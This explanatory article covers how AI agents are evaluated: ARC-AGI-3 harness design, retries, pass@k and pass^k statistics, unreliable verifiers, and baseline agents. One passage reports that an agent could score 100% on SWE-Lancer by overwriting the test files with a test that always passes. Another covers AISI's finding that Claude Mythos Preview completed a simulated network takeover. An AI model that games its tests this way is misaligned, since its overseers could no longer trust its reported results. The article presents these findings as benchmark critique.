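With Anthropic's Fable 5, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on the public games in a single pass. Strands Agents, a software project, cites research that found PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. Strands Agents is an interested party because its own agent builds on PRO-LONG, but the finding makes sense, since searching a log for a few relevant lines should use fewer tokens than repeatedly sending the model a long history.

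### Understanding or failure

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI agents would often solve a game but use many more actions than a person. It now says this remains true of brute-force approaches, but that frontier models show a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

Rodionov's first results mostly fit this description. With GPT-5.5, his agent scored between 57% and 100% on the 15 games it finished, and between 0% and 40% on the 10 it didn't. But language-model agents can also clear levels slowly. In sk48, the agent cleared seven of the eight levels with 3,496 actions and scored only 11%. In a run that Rodionov later excluded for technical reasons, an agent needed 1,008 actions to clear the first level of the same game, where the human baseline is 61.

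The official test may hide some of these cases, because its cut-off turns a slow success into a failure. On the first level of sk48, the cut-off would apply after about 305 actions. It can't explain why Astra so often used fewer actions than people, but it makes the division between success and failure look sharper than it is.

The pattern is also hard to interpret because ARC Prize infers understanding from efficient play. If a model counts as understanding a game when it plays efficiently, the claim that models play efficiently once they understand is true by definition. Testing that claim would require a separate measure of understanding, such as prediction questions.

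### Whose learning a harness measures

The Foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because people design them. A harness may contain advice about how to explore, which tools to use or what kind of rules to expect. When an agent with such a harness does well, some of the learning was done by the designer. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation writes that it wants to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into a specialised system. Chollet adds that ordinary people can play the games without task-specific guidance.

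The Foundation's main evidence was the Duke harness. Using it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but zero on bp35. The designers built the harness without seeing either game, so the difference in scores doesn't show that it helped only on games they knew, although The Decoder described the tr87 variant as a known environment.

The Duke harness lets the model run Python code to retrieve and reorganise information from its own action history. Given OpenAI's later test, this better access to memory is at least as plausible an explanation for the 97.1% result as the handcrafted strategy the Foundation credited.

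Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica AI, instead uses one agent to direct the work without interacting with the game. This agent sends other agents to play and report back in short summaries, so it can follow a long game without filling its context with frames. Both harnesses solved all three public games available at the time, but these results don't show how well they would do on the hidden set.

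OpenAI objects that no test measures a model alone. A harness that discards reasoning is also a design choice, and it puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Astra results support this objection. The Provider Adapter contains no game-playing strategy, so its designers can't have supplied the knowledge that raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Astra must have been able to work out the rules in both cases, but lost track of them more often with the Standard harness.

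Other harnesses are harder to classify. Rodionov's prompts contain nothing about particular games, but they instruct the agent to infer rules, test them and plan with them, which is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. Lehmann and colleagues improved Tycho by reading their agents' complaints after each run and fixing recurring problems, such as missing frames at the end of a level and a wrong account of how resets work. Some of these fixes only removed obstacles, but others gave the system information about the benchmark's format that later agents would otherwise have had to learn.

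Chollet's rule would exclude Rodionov's system and Tycho and allow retained reasoning, which seems about right for a test of general ability. But the rule depends on where a technique comes from, and that can change. The Foundation expects commercial models to absorb the best ideas from harnesses, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. If a developer trained its next model to write and verify a program for every unfamiliar task, the official leaderboard would count that technique as part of the model's ability, though it now treats it as outside help. This would be fair if the technique worked on all kinds of tasks, but a score on ARC-AGI-3 alone couldn't establish that.

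ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model in its developer's own products.

### Training on similar games

A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on imitations of the benchmark, as the Foundation suspects happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The hidden games differ from the public ones but share the same grid, controls and level structure, so a model could learn useful habits from thousands of imitations without seeing a hidden game. For example, it might learn to test every control first or to look for a picture of the target.

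Unlike earlier models, Claude Opus 5 was in development after the format became public, so Anthropic had the chance to train for it. The Decoder considers such training a plausible explanation for some of Opus 5's gain, but stresses that having the chance doesn't show that Anthropic did so. ARC Prize instead credits stronger logical reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, but that his benchmark can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC-AGI-3's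 squared scoring may also explain some of the difference in gains, since an agent that halves its actions on a level can quadruple its score for that level.

Other results are hard to explain by such training. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's public score without changing the model, and the same version of Astra got very different results in the two harnesses. Training may have affected how well these models could play, but it can't explain the differences between harnesses. Opus 4.8 scored 79% with Tycho's searchable record and no required world model. If The Decoder is right that Anthropic developed Opus 4.8 before the format was public, the model had most of the ability to play these games before anyone could have trained for them.

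Progress has extended beyond colourful grids to text games. On Learn2Play Bench, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. This suggests that Astra is better at learning unfamiliar games in general, although training on ARC-like puzzles could also have contributed to that.

Developers have disclosed little that would settle the matter. The Decoder reported in July that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain. OpenAI says in its post about the two settings that it trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning through a conversation, but it doesn't say whether their training included games like these. The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It tests commercial models through an API, so it has to rely on their developers to say whether they specially prepared them.

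## Retries, budgets and baselines in evaluating agents

ARC-AGI-3 lowers an agent's score for every unnecessary action, while most tests of coding, web and computer-use agents check only the final result, such as a repaired program or a changed order in a shop's database, and report the share of tasks completed. Many evaluators let the agent try each task several times, so a score can rise because the agent got better or because it got more tries.

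### Three ways to retry

Suppose a coding agent's first patch for a bug fails. In an independent retry, the agent starts again from the original repository with no memory of the first patch. In a retry with memory, it keeps a record of what it tried or some lesson from the failure. In verifier-selected retries, the agent writes many patches and a verifier, such as a test suite, picks one that works. Developers often combine these methods, for example by giving an agent both a memory and a test suite.

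Learn2Play Bench shows how much of a good result can come from variation between attempts alone. Using Kimi K3, Li and colleagues compared an agent that forgot everything between attempts with one that kept full records. The agent without records learned almost nothing from one attempt to the next, with a Learning Gain of 0.3 points against 16.9 for the agent with records. Yet its best attempts averaged 54.7, compared with 31.9 for its typical attempts. Reporting only the best attempts would make it look fairly close to the agent with records, which reached 63.3.

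The simplest thing an agent can learn from one attempt and use in the next is whether its answer was right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The study, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, let six models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved".

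On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult academic questions, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the model received a verdict on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, the gains were 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. A run in either condition counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so the verdicts helped mainly by leading the model to keep looking. Without them, 98% of the HLE runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer.

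### Pass@k, pass^k and the mean success rate

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts with measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) is 97.2%, while the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.0006%. This agent suits someone who can check ten results and discard the failures, but not someone who needs it to work ten times in a row.

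The mean success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. It doesn't depend on k, but it hides how the successes are spread across tasks. These two agents have the same mean:

| Agent | Mean success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| Always solves 30% of tasks, never the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Retries greatly change the first agent's score but not the second's. An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them across tasks. Putting the overall mean into the formulas would wrongly give both agents the figures in the top row.

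The true value of p is unknown, so evaluators estimate these measures from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in N attempts, the usual estimate of pass@k is:

1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. For pass^k, the estimate is the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. Of the 45 pairs, 3 contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6.7%. Putting 3/10 into the formulas for independent attempts would give 83.2% and 9%. On average, this shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

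### Three completed attacks in ten attempts

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how Anthropic's model performed on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18.

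Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview has a 30% chance of success per attempt. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A 30% rate would give a 97.2% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10), but a 7% rate would give only about 50%. AISI acknowledges in its work on computing budgets that its samples are too small for precise success rates.

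The same problem affects comparisons between models. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, they would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

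The right measure also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. An attacker who could retry freely in such a network would care about pass@k. On a defended network, one failure might end the campaign. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and defenders notice half of the failures and shut the attacker out. Even with no other limit on attempts, the attacker would eventually succeed only about 46% of the time.

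### One long attempt or many short ones

Each attempt at The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers earlier models on the same network, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

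More attempts can't always replace longer ones. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all fail, even though together they use as many tokens as a single attempt of 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter, independent runs on five benchmarks, using the same total number of tokens for both approaches. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

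| Benchmark | Subject | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| HLE | Academic questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The largest gains are on HealthBench and HLE, the two benchmarks where a real user would have the most trouble identifying the best answer. A patient with ten pieces of medical advice has no answer key, whereas a programmer with ten patches can at least run some tests. The HealthBench and HLE figures are therefore good evidence that the models can produce better answers, but not that a user would get them.

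Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from that benchmark.

The token budget can also change how fast the field appears to be progressing. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

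To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. This rule is sensible, but it reduces lucky passes without eliminating them. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would pass 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success were enough. The rule also doesn't exclude brute force within a run. If a model can list 12 plausible answers to a question and learns after trying each one whether it was right, it will succeed in all five runs without knowing in advance which answer is correct.

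### Repeated sampling and its verifiers

Researchers studied large numbers of retries well before these agents existed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from language models. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

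The 56% is a pass@250 score, and the benchmark's own tests were used to determine which attempts succeeded. Developers wrote some of those tests together with the real fix, so a programmer facing a new bug usually doesn't have them. The same agent would therefore be less useful in practice than the comparison with 43% suggests.

A rare success in repeated sampling can come from sound reasoning rather than blind guessing. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 15 correct answers to school mathematics problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. The reasoning was sound in 11 of them, and three more belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. However, more samples do not always help. Models from the Pythia family solved no programming-contest problems in 10,000 tries each.

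Without a verifier, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappears. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answer by taking the most common one and by scoring the samples with another model. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote will not choose a correct answer that appears only five times in 10,000 samples.

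*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that resampling until a solution passes doesn't guarantee a correct result, because verifiers such as unit tests and language-model judges sometimes accept wrong solutions. Suppose 10% of an agent's patches are correct, and the tests accept every correct patch and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, the tests accept 100 correct and 45 wrong, so an accepted patch has a 69% chance of being correct. If only 1% of the patches are correct, this chance falls to 17%.

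More attempts make it more likely that the tests will accept a solution, but they don make an accepted solution more likely to be correct. On a benchmark with both easy and hard tasks, more attempts lower the share of accepted solutions that are correct, because the agent soon finishes the easy tasks and uses its later attempts on the hard ones, where most accepted solutions are wrong.

Retries are especially likely to get a bad patch past tests that give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. If a test suite accepts a bad patch 5% of the time, an agent with 250 tries is almost certain to get one through. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In a collection of programming-contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the collection listed as correct.

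### Plain retries and agents that do nothing

If retrying alone can raise a score, a complicated agent has to beat simple retries before its design deserves the credit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They tested three simple baselines:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times, whenever its code fails the example tests in the problem.
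- Warming does the same but makes the model's output more random each time.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

The elaborate agents debugged their code, reflected on their mistakes or explored several solutions in parallel, but even the best of them were not significantly more accurate than the warming baseline. One of the elaborate agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as warming. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that planning and reflection caused these agents' high scores. They acknowledge that such techniques may help on harder tasks. HumanEval is easy enough that the baselines left little room for improvement.

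An even simpler baseline, an agent that does nothing, can expose a broken benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The agent should refuse, and the scorer checks this by confirming that the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

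Reporting pass^k doesn't help here, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. Its pass@k and pass^k are both 38% for any k, which makes it perfectly reliable by this measure.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the do-nothing agent passes 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that 5 of 115 retail tasks, or 4%, require no database change and no reply. The same paper reports that the scorer correctly failed a successful run after one database entry was corrupted.

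Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks and found problems with scoring in seven and with task setup in seven. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, the scorer checked a log for a particular command but not whether the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5%. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed, which instead lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

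*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes benchmark tools that can report a change as successful without making it. An agent that relies on such a report has no reason to try again, so it may fail because of the tool's error rather than its own.

Even a correct verdict doesn't show how the agent succeeded. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates whether a result occurred from whether it depended on information the agent found. For example, a test can confirm that an agent booked the cheapest flight, but not whether it compared prices or just picked the first flight on the list.

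### When brute force is a sound method

Brute force is still a good way to get work done when attempts take little time and compute, failures are reversible and the verifier is reliable.

Proof search meets all three conditions. In a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so a proof that passes is valid however the agent found it. A failed attempt wastes only computation. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs a cent, a proof costs $10 on average, and the 999 failed attempts are no reason to reject it. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so a person has to, but only once.

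Brown and colleagues calculated that five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's cheap model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. If the tests are good and each attempt runs in a disposable copy of the repository, the cheaper method is better. AISI likewise finds that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work.

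In general, another attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than the time and resources it would use plus any damage a failure might do. Each failure should also lower the estimated chance of success. An agent that has failed 50 times at something it supposedly does 10% of the time probably can't do it.

### When retries do harm

An agent that works on live systems can't always undo a failure, so a high success rate on the first attempt also makes it safer. Suppose each attempt to correct a customer's record has a 10% chance of success and a 2% chance of permanently deleting something. An agent that retries until one or the other happens will delete something one time in six. If its chance of success were 60% and the risk were the same, it would do so about one time in 31.

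Some systems limit the number of tries. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a login procedure on each try, its pass@100 is 99.4%. But if the website locks the account after five failures, the relevant figure is pass@5, which is 23%. Such limits can also distort a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found rate limits on WebArena's test websites had kept agents from completing tasks.

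Other errors take up people's time because someone has to find them. If an agent produces 20 versions of a legal summary and no program can tell which is accurate, a lawyer has to read them all, which may take longer than writing one.

Benchmarks tend not to count the harm done by failed attempts because they restore the environment after every attempt. An agent gets the same pass@10 score whether it sends nine wrong emails before the right one or writes nine drafts and sends only the last.

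### What an evaluation should report

Each item in this list guards against a particular mistake in reading an agent's score.

| What to report | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, what the agent remembered between them, whether it learned that it had failed, and which result counted | Taking the best of many attempts for a typical one |
| Actions, including those in failed attempts, with harmful ones listed separately | Overlooking trial and error that would do damage outside the test |
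| Computation and cost | Crediting a clever design with gains that came from spending more |
| Success at several budgets | Taking an attempt that ended too early for a lack of ability |
| Results for do-nothing, random, recorded-search and plain-retry agents | Crediting the agent with successes that need no understanding |
| Results on unseen tasks | Taking recall for learning |
| Results on altered versions of the same tasks | Taking a memorised route for a general rule |
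| Results for people on first contact, including those who failed | Comparing the agent with experts or with selected successes |
| A manual check of some passes and some failures | Trusting a faulty verifier |

A do-nothing baseline reveals a broken scorer, a random agent shows how well an agent can score by luck, and recorded search shows which tasks an agent can solve by working through the options. Plain retries with the same model show whether the harness improves performance.

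Evaluators need to check failures as well as passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that benchmarks marked as failures, to separate the agents' mistakes from broken tasks and faulty scoring. Because the audit covers only failures, it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

Counting actions takes more care outside games. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't count tool calls or retries inside the model, because they don't change the game. But a coding agent's tool calls often change its environment. An evaluator should count the calls that change something, such as deleting a file, and report the rest, such as reading one, as computation.

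Reporting all of these results for a long task would be expensive, since ten attempts at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens. But some of the most useful items are easy to provide. A do-nothing baseline needs no model calls, and describing the retry rules takes a few sentences.

### The standard applied to an invented result

Suppose a company announces that its web agent completes 84% of 100 tasks in an online shop's order system, such as refunding a purchase or changing an address. The announcement gives no other details, so a customer asks for the items in the table.

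The company explains that the agent had up to ten independent attempts at each task. Each attempt began with a fresh copy of the shop, and the benchmark's scorer stopped the agent as soon as it completed the task. The agent completed 46 tasks on the first attempt, 75 within five and 84 within ten. The 84% is therefore a pass@10 score, and the first-attempt success rate is 46%.

The agent completed 84 tasks in 364 attempts, so 280 attempts failed. In 42 of those failures, it changed the wrong order, which is one wrong change for every two tasks it completed. The headline score doesn't count these changes because the benchmark restored the shop between attempts.

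Accounting for the baselines lowers the score further. An agent that does nothing passes 8 tasks, and a recorded search that clicks on everything it hasn't tried passes 11. If the company's agent passed the 8 do-nothing tasks on its first attempts, it completed 38 of the other 92, or 41%. With the same ten attempts, the same model in a basic harness completes 81 tasks for $120, while the company's agent completes 84 for $328. The three-task difference could easily be luck, so there is little evidence that the company's harness improves on plain retries.

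The agent solves 37 of 100 new tasks from a different shop on the first attempt. When the evaluators change the names and page layout in the 46 tasks it had solved on the first attempt, it again solves 35 of them on the first attempt, so it hasn't only memorised sequences of clicks. People who have never used the system complete 78% of the original tasks on their first attempt, with a median of 14 actions in the tasks they complete, compared with 31 for the agent.

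The announcement was accurate, and 84% is a reasonable estimate for a customer who can test every change on a copy of this shop and has a scorer as good as the benchmark's. A customer who wants the agent to work on live orders in an unfamiliar shop should expect closer to 37%, and should ask how often its first attempts change the wrong order.
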